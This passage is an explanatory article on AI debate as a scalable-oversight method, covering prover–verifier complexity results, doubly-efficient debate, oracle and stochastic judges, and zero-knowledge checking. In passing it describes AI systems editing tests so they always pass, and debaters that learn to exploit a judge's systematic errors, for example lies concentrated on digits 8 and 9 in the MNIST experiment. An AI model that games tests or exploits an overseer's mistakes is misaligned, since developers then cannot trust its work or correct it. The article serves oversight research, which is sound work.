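# What is lost when AI oversight is modeled as a prover–verifier protocol

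## How a debate before a human judge becomes a protocol with provers and a verifier

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines scalable oversight, roughly, as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though the people who judge them have limited skill and time. Debate is one of several proposed solutions. Two AI models argue about an answer, a human judge decides which is right, and the developer rewards the models accordingly.

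Much of the theory behind debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem takes to solve. Complexity theorists have long studied a setting that looks similar, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* to accept a claim. They can prove which claims the verifier will accept. Applying such a proof to AI changes a good deal about how the debate is described, because one has to treat the models as provers and the human judge, together with the rules of the debate, as the verifier.

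*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of the practical problem. A developer asks an AI agent to carry out a research project in quantitative social science, and the agent returns a paper and the code behind it. The agent has made many choices among plausible options. It should also have followed unwritten rules, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the whole output very hard to judge directly. A developer who rewards whatever looks good may also be rewarding cheating. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, for example, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass.

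So the developer brings in a second model and rewards it for finding faults in the first one's work. This helps because checking one alleged fault is usually easier than checking a whole paper. But the second model's objections may also be wrong, so the first model should be able to explain what is wrong with them. That explanation may contain an error too, which the second model should be able to point out.

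### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this back-and-forth into a game. All three were at OpenAI at the time. The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
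5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is meant to train the models. Once trained, a model can simply answer questions, stopping after rule 2.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Nobody lists all the considerations for and against each place. Alice also can't change her answer to Hawaii halfway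 through. If she tries, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

A debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments. Whether an answer is right depends on the whole tree, which is too large for any judge to read. But if both debaters choose their strongest move at every point, the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell which opening move is best but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

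All of this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Complexity theory offers an artificial setting in which one can prove something like it.

### Provers, verifiers and three classes of problem

The simplest prover–verifier protocols have only one prover. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes one through a story about King Arthur and Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard. Merlin wants to convince Arthur that two networks of about 10,000 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Arthur could never check every relabelling. Instead, he secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks Merlin which one he started from.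 If the networks are different, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so Merlin has to guess. He then answers *k* challenges correctly with probability 1/2^*k*, which is negligible after a hundred challenges.

Protocols like this have two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can't get the verifier to accept a false one, except with small probability. Aaronson points out that Arthur's test is sound only if Merlin can't look into Arthur's study to see which network he picked, which Arthur has to believe on grounds outside the mathematics. Oversight protocols depend on similar outside assumptions about what the models can compute and what the judge gets right.

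To say how much a protocol achieves, complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with *n*, the length of the question. They consider polynomial growth, such as *n*² or *n*³, reasonable and exponential growth, such as 2^*n*, unreasonable.

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Multiplying two numbers is an easy case.
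- **NP** contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. A Sudoku is the usual illustration.
- **PSPACE** contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE is large because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time. A program that loops through every number of *n* digits needs an exponential number of steps, but it only has to store the current number and any running tally. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that PSPACE is larger than P. So any statement about how much a debate adds to what the judge could work out alone depends on an assumption that is widely believed but unproven.

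### From the game to a formula

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice tries to make *H* output 1, and Bob tries to make it output 0. This differs slightly from the game above, where both debaters could give the same answer, because one debater must now always argue for the false answer.

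If the debaters say nothing, the judge answers alone and the result is *H*(*q*). This covers the problems in the complexity class P, and Irving and colleagues liken it to supervised learning, where a model learns from answers that people can produce themselves.

If Alice can make one statement, *x*₀, the answer is yes exactly when *H*(*q*, *x*₀) = 1 for some *x*₀. This is NP, with *x*₀ as the filled-in Sudoku. The machine learning counterpart is a single model trained by reinforcement learning, which can do things the judge can't, as long as the judge can recognise a good result.

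Next, let Bob reply with *x*₁. Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply, so the condition becomes "there is an *x*₀ such that for all *x*₁, *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁) = 1". The opening of the vacation debate has this shape. Alaska stands only if Bob can't name anywhere better. Every further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob. With the usual symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all"), a longer debate comes to

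∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, meaning that she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer such that, whatever he replies to that, and so on, with *H* outputting 1 at the end. If the formula is false, negating it swaps every "there is" with a "for all", so Bob has a winning strategy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write out the two conditions in *Debate is efficient with your time* and note that they are exact complements. One side can therefore always force a win, and with perfect play the verdict of *H* always matches the truth of the formula.

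A debate with a fixed number of turns can settle only problems on one fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. For each such problem, by a theorem in the 2018 paper, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

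Debate can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. It can't solve more, because a computer with polynomial memory could evaluate the formula by itself. The computer tries the possible moves one after another, keeping only the current line of play and a few notes about which branches it has finished. That takes exponential time but little memory.

It also can't be less, and the argument for this takes the form of a debate. Suppose a computation uses *s* bits of memory. Those bits can be in at most 2^*s* states, and a computation that returns to an earlier state loops forever, so one that finishes does so within 2^*s* steps. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes" and writes down what the memory contains at the halfway step. Bob says which half of the run he disputes, Alice writes down the contents in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. If her original claim is false,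 at least one half is false whatever midpoint she writes down, so Bob can always choose a false half. After about *s* rounds a single step is left, and *H* checks it against the rules of the machine.

Li and colleagues trace the mathematics of debate to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on "alternating" computations. Shamir later proved that a single prover, like two debaters, can reach PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result fails once the computation has to consult something like human judgement, which nobody can write out as code, while the result for two debaters still holds.

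In the theorem, the problem comes first, and one then chooses a judge *H* to suit it. An overseer instead starts with a particular human judge, some freedom over the instructions, and questions that were not picked to suit the judge or the instructions. The theorem does not guarantee that this judge is a suitable *H*. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this, taking the result to suggest that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the models' capacity limits debate in practice, and saying that it remains to be seen whether people are above it.

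### Counting primes

The paper's best-known example is counting the primes below 2^*n*. An algorithm can test any single number in polynomial time, but there are 2^*n* numbers to test.

Take *n* = 4, so that the numbers run from 0 to 15. There are six primes among them: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose that Alice claims there are seven. The rules oblige her to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is false. Then she has to split that half in the same way. The debate might go like this:

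| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. *H* tests the claim, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

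She could have put the error somewhere else, but she couldn't have got rid of it. *H* checks at each stage that the two parts add up to the whole, and if they do and the whole is false, at least one part must be false as well. Had she said six and split the range honestly each time, Bob would have had nothing to pick. Whatever path he chose, her last claim would have been true. (An Alice who starts with the right total and then splits it wrongly can still lose. Completeness protects only a prover who stays honest throughout.)

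Reducing a range of 2^*n* numbers to a single number takes *n* halvings, so sixteen numbers take four. For *n* = 100, the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers, but the judge does only a hundred additions and one primality test. According to the 2018 paper, the best known way to compute the count directly takes a little over 2^(*n*/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ for *n* = 100.

The judge can get by with even less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues find that, for essentially everything debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of *n*. One debater writes out the whole computation, including the judge's own, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge reads only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary operations, the judge reads 23 bits.

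To know which half of the range has a false count, Bob needs the true counts, and finding them for 10³⁰ numbers is the entire difficulty. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no trained model has.

### What stands in for what

Completeness and soundness need restating when there are two provers, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) do this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Completeness requires that when the right answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the verifier with probability at least *c*, for some *c* above one half, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that when the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of success to at most *s*, for some *s* below one half, whatever Alice does. When nothing in the protocol is random, as in the prime-counting game, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.

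The second condition puts the judge in a different position from Arthur, who protected himself by shuffling in secret. The judge of a debate is protected only if Bob is both able and willing to refute a lie. Chen and colleagues object to debate on these grounds. They doubt that it is realistic to expect two models with the right incentives and the same abilities, one of which is truthful, and truthfulness worries them most. The 2018 proposal, however, doesn't appoint either model as the honest debater. The hope is that both learn to be honest because honesty wins, which moves the burden onto the judge and the training.

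These are the substitutions that take one from the real situation to the theorem:

| In oversight | In the protocol | What the substitution assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A human judge with written instructions | A polynomial-time algorithm *H* | The judge decides the last point in dispute correctly, every time |
| Two trained models | Two debaters with unlimited computing power | If a winning move exists, the debater finds it |
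| A question in ordinary language | A yes-or-no problem | The question has one exact answer |
| Training by self-play | Optimal play on both sides | Training gets to optimal play, or close enough for the guarantee to hold |
| A model that its developer can inspect | A prover that only sends messages | The messages are all there is to go on |

Some of these simplifications matter less than others. Turning a question into a yes-or-no problem is harmless if the only problem is that the answer is long, because one can ask about it piece by piece. It is more serious if the answer is a matter of degree. Looking only at messages also leaves out useful evidence, such as the debaters' internal activations. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, which they think would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

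Replacing the human judge with a verifier is probably the most questionable step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that most existing oversight protocols break a hard task into subtasks and assume that a single person can judge each one clearly and correctly. One of its example subtasks is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming against its developers. Splitting up the original task may well lead to questions like this, on which experts disagree, rather than easily checked ones such as whether 15 is prime.

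Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and say that they don't expect any practical learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the analogy that, at least in theory, the limit could lie in the models and our ability to train them, and no longer in the human feedback. Their list of future work begins with a call for richer theoretical models, noting that the existing one assumes judges who never make errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. They also knew of no theory to explain why self-play should settle reliably on optimal play.

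## The judge as an oracle, and errors that are random

The judge *H* in the 2018 theorem is an algorithm, so somebody could in principle write down its code. Nobody can do this for a lawyer who decides whether a clause is fair or a statistician who decides whether a study is sound, so a developer can only ask them and see what they answer. Complexity theorists model such a source of answers as an *oracle*. It answers each query in one step, and the computation that queries it has no access to how the answer was produced.

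*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses this model. Its oracle *O* takes a query of *l* bits and returns 0 or 1. The task is a program *M* that can consult the oracle as it runs. In practice, *M* would be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and *O* would be human judgement plus anything else one has to look up or measure, such as search results or camera images. The paper's example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A model following the instructions would search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Running the statistics is ordinary computation, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires a query to the oracle.

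Modelling the judge this way also lets one count human judgements, which are slow and expensive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, gives the example of Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in those laws gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. It seems that expert lawyers would have to check every line of a law drafted by a language model before anyone could trust it, and do so for each training example. The aim is to give the model the same incentives it would have under that full check, while asking the lawyers about far less.

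The debaters can query the oracle too, but when Alice queries *O*, she predicts what a human rater would say. When the judge queries *O*, a rater actually answers, and only these queries count as human effort. The model therefore assumes that the debaters predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the debaters' ability. After training, no rater takes part, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. Later work, such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), uses the same interpretation of the program and the oracle.

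### Checking one step

Suppose that *M* takes *T* steps on some question, and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". The main protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole computation, including the answer she predicts for each query to the oracle.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads that step and those entries, and checks whether the step follows. If the step is a query, the judge puts it to the oracle. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

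If the answer is "yes", an honest Alice writes the true transcript, which has no errors for Bob to point out. If the answer is "no", Alice's transcript ends in a false "yes", so at least one step doesn't follow from the entries before it. (If every step followed, the transcript would be the true run of *M*.) Bob can find such a step by running *M* himself and looking for the first place where his transcript differs from hers.

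In the caffeine example, Alice might leave out an inconvenient trial, claiming that a rater would call it flawed. Bob points to that decision, a rater looks at the trial, and no human reviews the rest of the meta-analysis.

An honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, enough to run *M* once and do some bookkeeping. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T* and at most one query to the oracle, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the protocol *doubly efficient* because the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than they do.

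This removes an odd feature of the 2018 theorem, in which an honest debater might need exponential time to find the right reply. Here the honest debater wins in polynomial time even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. This formalizes the hope that refuting a lie takes less work than constructing it.

The judge must be able to jump to any part of the transcript. If the judge can only follow a debate from beginning to end, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving argument for PSPACE instead, and the judge's time then grows with *M*'s memory use. They also cover the case where the developer has no plan to give the model. In that case, Alice first proposes a plan and justifies it, and *M* becomes the instruction to check every step of the plan and then carry it out.

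All of this requires debaters who can write out a complete transcript that a person could check from start to finish, given enough time. Later protocols try to avoid this requirement.

### Theorems that fail with a black-box judge

A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all the parties are given the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The debate theorems relativize because the judge only has to carry out one step of *M* at the end of the debate, and an oracle query counts as one step. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the oracle works.

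Shamir's single-prover theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, does not relativize. His proof rewrites the computation as a polynomial, and the verifier asks the prover for its values at points that don't correspond to any real input. This works if one has the formula, but a human judge can't be queried at those extra points. A rater can say whether study A is flawed, or whether study B is, but no question amounts to three times A minus twice B. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the theorem still holds if the verifier also gets a "low-degree extension" of the oracle, a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on every real query and has values elsewhere too. One can build such an extension for a database, as Chen and colleagues explain, but human judgement doesn't come with one.

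The PCP theorem has the same limitation. It shows how to encode the solution to a problem so that a verifier can test it by reading only three randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false once computations can consult a black box.

A cleverer single-prover protocol can't fix this for every computation either. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that efficient interactive proofs for arbitrary computations with an oracle don't exist. For example, a computation might query the oracle with a thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions and output whether the number of yeses is even. A dishonest prover can flip the result by changing one answer. A judge who checks ten of the answers at random has a 1% chance of finding the change, and only a judge who checks all thousand can be sure of finding it. In a debate, Bob can point the judge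 to the changed answer.

*The Need to Relativise in Debate* (Irving and Marshall, 2025) draws a general rule from facts like these, which Chen and colleagues quote as "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This seems right as a filter, because anyone who applies IP = PSPACE to a human judge needs to explain what replaces the algebra. As a strict requirement, it goes further than the impossibility proof, which uses an oracle with random answers and a computation that depends on every one of them. Human judgement has plenty of structure, and an overseer can avoid such fragile computations, as Chen and colleagues do in protocols with a single prover.

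Relativizing also has a drawback, because a theorem that holds for every oracle holds for bad ones too. The model has no standard of truth other than the oracle's replies, so doubly-efficient debate guarantees only that the judge reaches the answer *M* would have reached with unlimited queries to *O*. If *O* is prejudiced against small trials, that answer reflects the prejudice, and the debate reproduces it.

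### Checking work on confidential data

Sometimes the judge should not see the evidence. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify this conclusion, but the employee doesn't want to hand over the records. Cryptographers call a protocol *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Such protocols exist for ordinary computations, under standard assumptions. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether they also exist for computations that consult an oracle, which in this example is a physician's judgement. They drop the requirement that verification be fast and let the verifier take longer than the computation itself.

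Even so, the answer is no in general. The proof uses a table with one row for each possible secret. In a simplified version, each row is a molecule, each of *m* columns is a laboratory test, and the oracle fills every cell at random with a pass or a fail. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test. There are 2^*m* molecules, and each passes all the tests with probability 1/2^*m*, so for large *m* there is about a 37% chance that no such molecule exists.

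In that case, a cheating prover can pick any row, pretend that all its cells are passes, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. A verifier can detect this only by testing that row's molecule, and ordering the test requires naming the molecule. So a verifier who reliably catches the cheat also learns the secret whenever the prover is honest.

Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can simply tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, one can treat Bob and the judge as a single larger verifier, and the same argument applies. (This step needs an honest Bob who runs in polynomial time, as in doubly-efficient debate.)

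Chiesa and colleagues avoid the problem by having the oracle attach a digital signature to every answer. The prover can then show, in zero knowledge, that it holds a full set of validly signed answers leading to its conclusion. The verifier contacts the oracle only once, to get the key for checking signatures. This works for every computation with an oracle, if certain standard cryptographic functions exist. It doesn't require an honest opponent or a computation that tolerates wrong answers. Chiesa and colleagues therefore offer it as a new general approach to scalable oversight.

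For human feedback, though, requiring signed answers gives up the main reduction in human work. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts the raters' answers, and a rater has to give only one. A signature requires a real answer, so the physician must answer and sign every question that comes up in the computation. The physician also sees the confidential data and has to be honest. Signing therefore makes the employer's work much lighter but not the physician's. Signed answers look better suited to laboratory tests that someone has to run anyway.

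### A judge who answers with probabilities

So far the oracle has given the same answer to a query every time. People are less consistent, and two raters often disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their protocol to a *stochastic* oracle, where each query has a fixed probability of getting a "yes" and each answer is an independent draw. For example, perhaps three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular trial.

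Alice can no longer write down a single correct answer to a query, so she states a probability, and the transcript continues with an answer drawn with that probability. To stop either debater from controlling the draw, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, which gives a random result if at least one of them picked at random.

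Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks Alice has stated a wrong probability. The judge then puts the query to many raters. If Alice said 3/4, for example, she wins when the share of raters who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

A dishonest Alice can exploit this by shifting every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Suppose the instructions call for a thousand separate checks, and the final answer is "yes" only if all of them pass. If each check passes with probability 99.99%, the answer is "yes" about 90% of the time. If Alice lowers each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the answer is "yes" only about 33% of the time.

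Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if each oracle probability changes by at most some amount δ, the probability that *M* outputs "yes" changes by less than *K* × δ. For the thousand checks, *K* must be above 570. A program that picks one of the thousand checks at random and returns its result has a *K* of about 1, because its probability of outputting "yes" is the average of the individual probabilities.

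The number of human answers and the debaters' work both grow with *K*². Running *M* once with a rater answering every query takes at most *T* answers, so the debate saves human effort only if *K*² is well below *T*. In the example of the thousand checks, *K*² is several hundred times larger than *T*. This restriction matters because *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the protocol as a way to oversee computations that the verifier couldn't feasibly perform itself. The guarantee is also weaker than before, since the honest debater now wins with probability at least 3/5.

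Even with *K* = 1, the judge in the published protocol draws 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 answers to the disputed query, or about 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with the proof assistant Lean 4. That version has different constants, which they advise readers to trust instead. They chose the constants to make a proof work, and a more careful design would presumably need fewer answers. But any design needs many answers if small differences in probability matter. A judge needs about half a million to tell a query with 75.0% agreement from one with 75.2% and be wrong no more than one time in twenty either way.

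### Asking again

In the stochastic model, a rater in the minority isn't mistaken. If a quarter of raters see no flaw, the correct probability that a rater sees one is 3/4. But many questions have a right answer, so we would also like to know what happens when the judge sometimes gets it wrong.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, and we take the majority of *k* answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of independent draws, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2*k*(0.9 − 0.5)²), or exp(−0.32*k*). With 44 answers, this is below one in a million. The bound is conservative, and an exact calculation shows that 23 answers are enough.

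The same bound for less accurate judges gives:

| Judge's accuracy | Bound on the majority's error | Answers needed to get below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | exp(−0.32*k*) | 44 |
| 75% | exp(−0.125*k*) | 111 |
| 60% | exp(−0.02*k*) | 691 |
| 51% | exp(−0.0002*k*) | 69,078 |

The 60% row also applies to whole debates. Since the honest side wins a stochastic debate with probability at least 3/5, a developer could run 691 independent debates on the same question and take the majority verdict.

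If raters agree at least 90% of the time on every query, one can define the oracle's answer as whatever most raters would say and use the simple protocol with one disputed step instead of the stochastic protocol. The judge then needs 44 answers instead of 20 million. The stochastic protocol is for queries on which raters are closely split and the size of the split affects the result.

The benefit of repetition depends mostly on the errors being independent. A rater who hears the same question 44 times will remember the first answer, so in practice repetition means asking other people or changing the wording. Chen and colleagues suggest doing both and taking a majority vote. That gives independent errors only if the raters don't share a misunderstanding. Judges who all get the same tenth of questions wrong are also "right 90% of the time", but 44 of their answers to a question are no better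 than one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave judges of this kind as an open problem.

### Counting the bits that the judge reads

The number of queries is one measure of the judge's work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer measure called *debate query complexity*, which is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a question correctly when the honest debater plays well. They model the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one.

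The debate then runs as before, with gate outputs in place of steps. If there are *s* gates, the judge reads log₂(*s*) bits to learn which gate Bob disputes, then three more bits for the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. The total is log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which gives the 23 bits for a million operations. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, Alice's transcript fills 137 gigabytes, and the judge reads 43 bits of the debate.

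This can't be improved much. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each based on those already read, can read fewer than 2^*q* different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge therefore needs to read at least log₂(*n*) bits. If the judge may choose bits at random and err one time in three, the bound falls by at most three bits.

It is also hard to show that any particular problem needs much more. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂(*n*) + 6 bits would imply that circuits for it need at least 8*n* gates, and the best such bound anyone has proved is about 5*n*.

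Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that the human's work grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, so doubling the input adds one bit. This is right about how much the judge has to read, but it leaves out most of what makes judging hard. Of the 43 bits, 40 are the address of a gate. To use the address, the judge has to know what kind of gate it is and where its inputs come from. The theorem assumes that everyone knows the circuit, and a computer could look these facts up. But in the caffeine example, the address leads to a clinical trial, and the bit to check is whether the trial has a clear flaw, which might take an afternoon to work out.

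The oracle model does slightly better, because it includes the length of the query in the judge's time and so counts the reading of the trial's description. Answering still counts as one step, whether the rater needs five seconds or a week. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists human-judgement oracles among its open problems, along with judges that the debaters can't see into, such as large language models.

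### Answers that depend on how one asks

An oracle's answers to a given query all come from one fixed distribution, regardless of earlier queries. Human answers shift with wording, order and context. A rater might agree that a trial has "a clear methodological flaw" and also that it is "sound enough to include". The same trial may look better to someone who has just read a terrible one.

The protocol itself adds a context effect. Alice's transcript should contain what a rater would say if simply asked, but raters only see steps that Bob has attacked. If they know this, they may look harder for a flaw or assume there is one, and Bob could then win against a correct transcript.

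In theory, one can repair the model by counting the question's wording, and everything the rater has already read, as part of the query. Each of these longer queries again has a fixed distribution of answers, so the theorems apply. But the judge has more to read. Two wordings of the same question also become unrelated queries, so a rater who answers them differently no longer counts as inconsistent in the model. And *M* has to specify the exact wording of every question, because otherwise the debaters can choose whichever wording helps them.

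A more practical fix is to design the procedure so that the assumption holds. The overseer picks a rater at random, picks a wording at random from a list written before the debate, and mixes disputed steps with undisputed ones so that the rater can't tell which is which. Every answer then comes from the same distribution, and repetition averages over the wordings as well as the raters. This requires extra judgements, many of them on steps that nobody disputes. It also works only if the wordings bias raters in different directions. If most of them push raters towards the same wrong answer, more repetitions will make that answer look more certain.

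## Judge errors that a debater can seek out

In a debate, one of the debaters chooses which question the judge has to answer, so errors that repetition doesn't remove matter more than they would if debaters only ran into them by chance.

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, and the judge always gets the same randomly distributed 0.1% of all questions wrong. The judge will then get about ten of the steps wrong, and the chance that it gets none wrong is 0.999^10,000, which is below 1 in 20,000. The judge would decide a randomly chosen step correctly 99.9% of the time, but it will almost always be wrong about a step chosen by a debater who knows its mistakes.

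| Steps in the argument | Steps the judge gets wrong, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A judge with a fresh 0.1% chance of a mistake at every answer has the same average accuracy as the first judge, but gives the debater no bad step to look for. Whichever step the debater picks, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1 in 1,000, and asking again lowers it further. The first judge's error rate would have to be about one in a million for a 10,000-step argument to be free of misjudged steps 99% of the time.

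Either debater can exploit the judge's errors. If Alice's argument is correct, a dishonest Bob can point to a sound step that the judge will reject. If Alice's claim is false and one false step is enough to reach it, she can put that step where the judge will accept it. Every other step follows from the ones before it, so Bob has nothing else to attack.

To seek out a judge's errors on purpose, a debater has to predict the judge's answers. Doubly-efficient debate already assumes that debaters can predict them, since this is how it saves human effort. Debaters can also learn to exploit errors through training without looking for them. A debater who happens on a misjudged step wins, and training reinforces the behavior that led to that step.

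This is all consistent with the theorem about doubly-efficient debate, which treats whatever a rater would say as correct. Li and colleagues keep that convention. Bob gains nothing by disputing a step where an honest Alice has predicted a rater's mistake. The result contains about ten wrong entries that neither debater chose.

Debaters can again select for the judge's errors whenever the procedure leaves them something to choose. In the one-statement debate of the 2018 paper, the answer is yes if there is a statement that the judge accepts. Suppose that the true answer is no, and that Alice has a million candidate statements, all of which an ideal judge would reject. A judge who is wrong about 0.1% of them accepts about a thousand, and Alice needs only one. The full procedure would be no safer than the debate in this case, because it also looks for any statement that the judge accepts.

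### Where the lies went in the MNIST experiment

An experiment in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues shows this kind of selection on a small scale. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, white on black. Two debaters saw an image and the judge didn't. One had to be honest and the other had to lie. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

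The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. The debaters were a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, using the judge to score them. They were therefore close to the debaters assumed in theory, who know exactly how the judge will react. For each image the program tried all nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them worked.

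| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed to a digit | Honest wins, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the right comparison for random pixels, because the judge still chooses among all ten digits and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. In the last column, the judge compares only two digits. So with six pixels, about half of the improvement came from having opponents choose the pixels, and the rest came from making the liar commit to a digit.

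Debate made the judge right more often, but it also changed which mistakes remained. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly irregularly over the digits, whereas in debate, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of the rules. An honest debater could have refuted a false claim of 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the game allowed only non-black pixels.

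So someone who knew only the 88.9% figure would be too confident when a debater claimed that an image showed an 8. The judge was a small network and one debater was assigned to lie, so the experiment gives no estimate for human judges. Later studies have measured how accurate human judges are in debates. The experiment does suggest asking which move the honest debater needed but didn't have when a debate goes wrong.

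### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats the judge's mistakes as a problem for the procedure that debate is meant to shorten. He writes *M*(*H*) for the result of running that procedure, *M*, in full, with a human, *H*, answering every query. A guarantee that the debate matches *M*(*H*) is useful only if *M*(*H*) is safe.

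That is a strong claim. *M* has to query *H* often enough to average out random errors, and where *H* is systematically wrong about a question, *M* has to reach the answer through other questions. Suppose raters always overrate trials by famous researchers. *M* might still work if it hides the names, or queries the raters separately about randomisation, sample size and dropouts.

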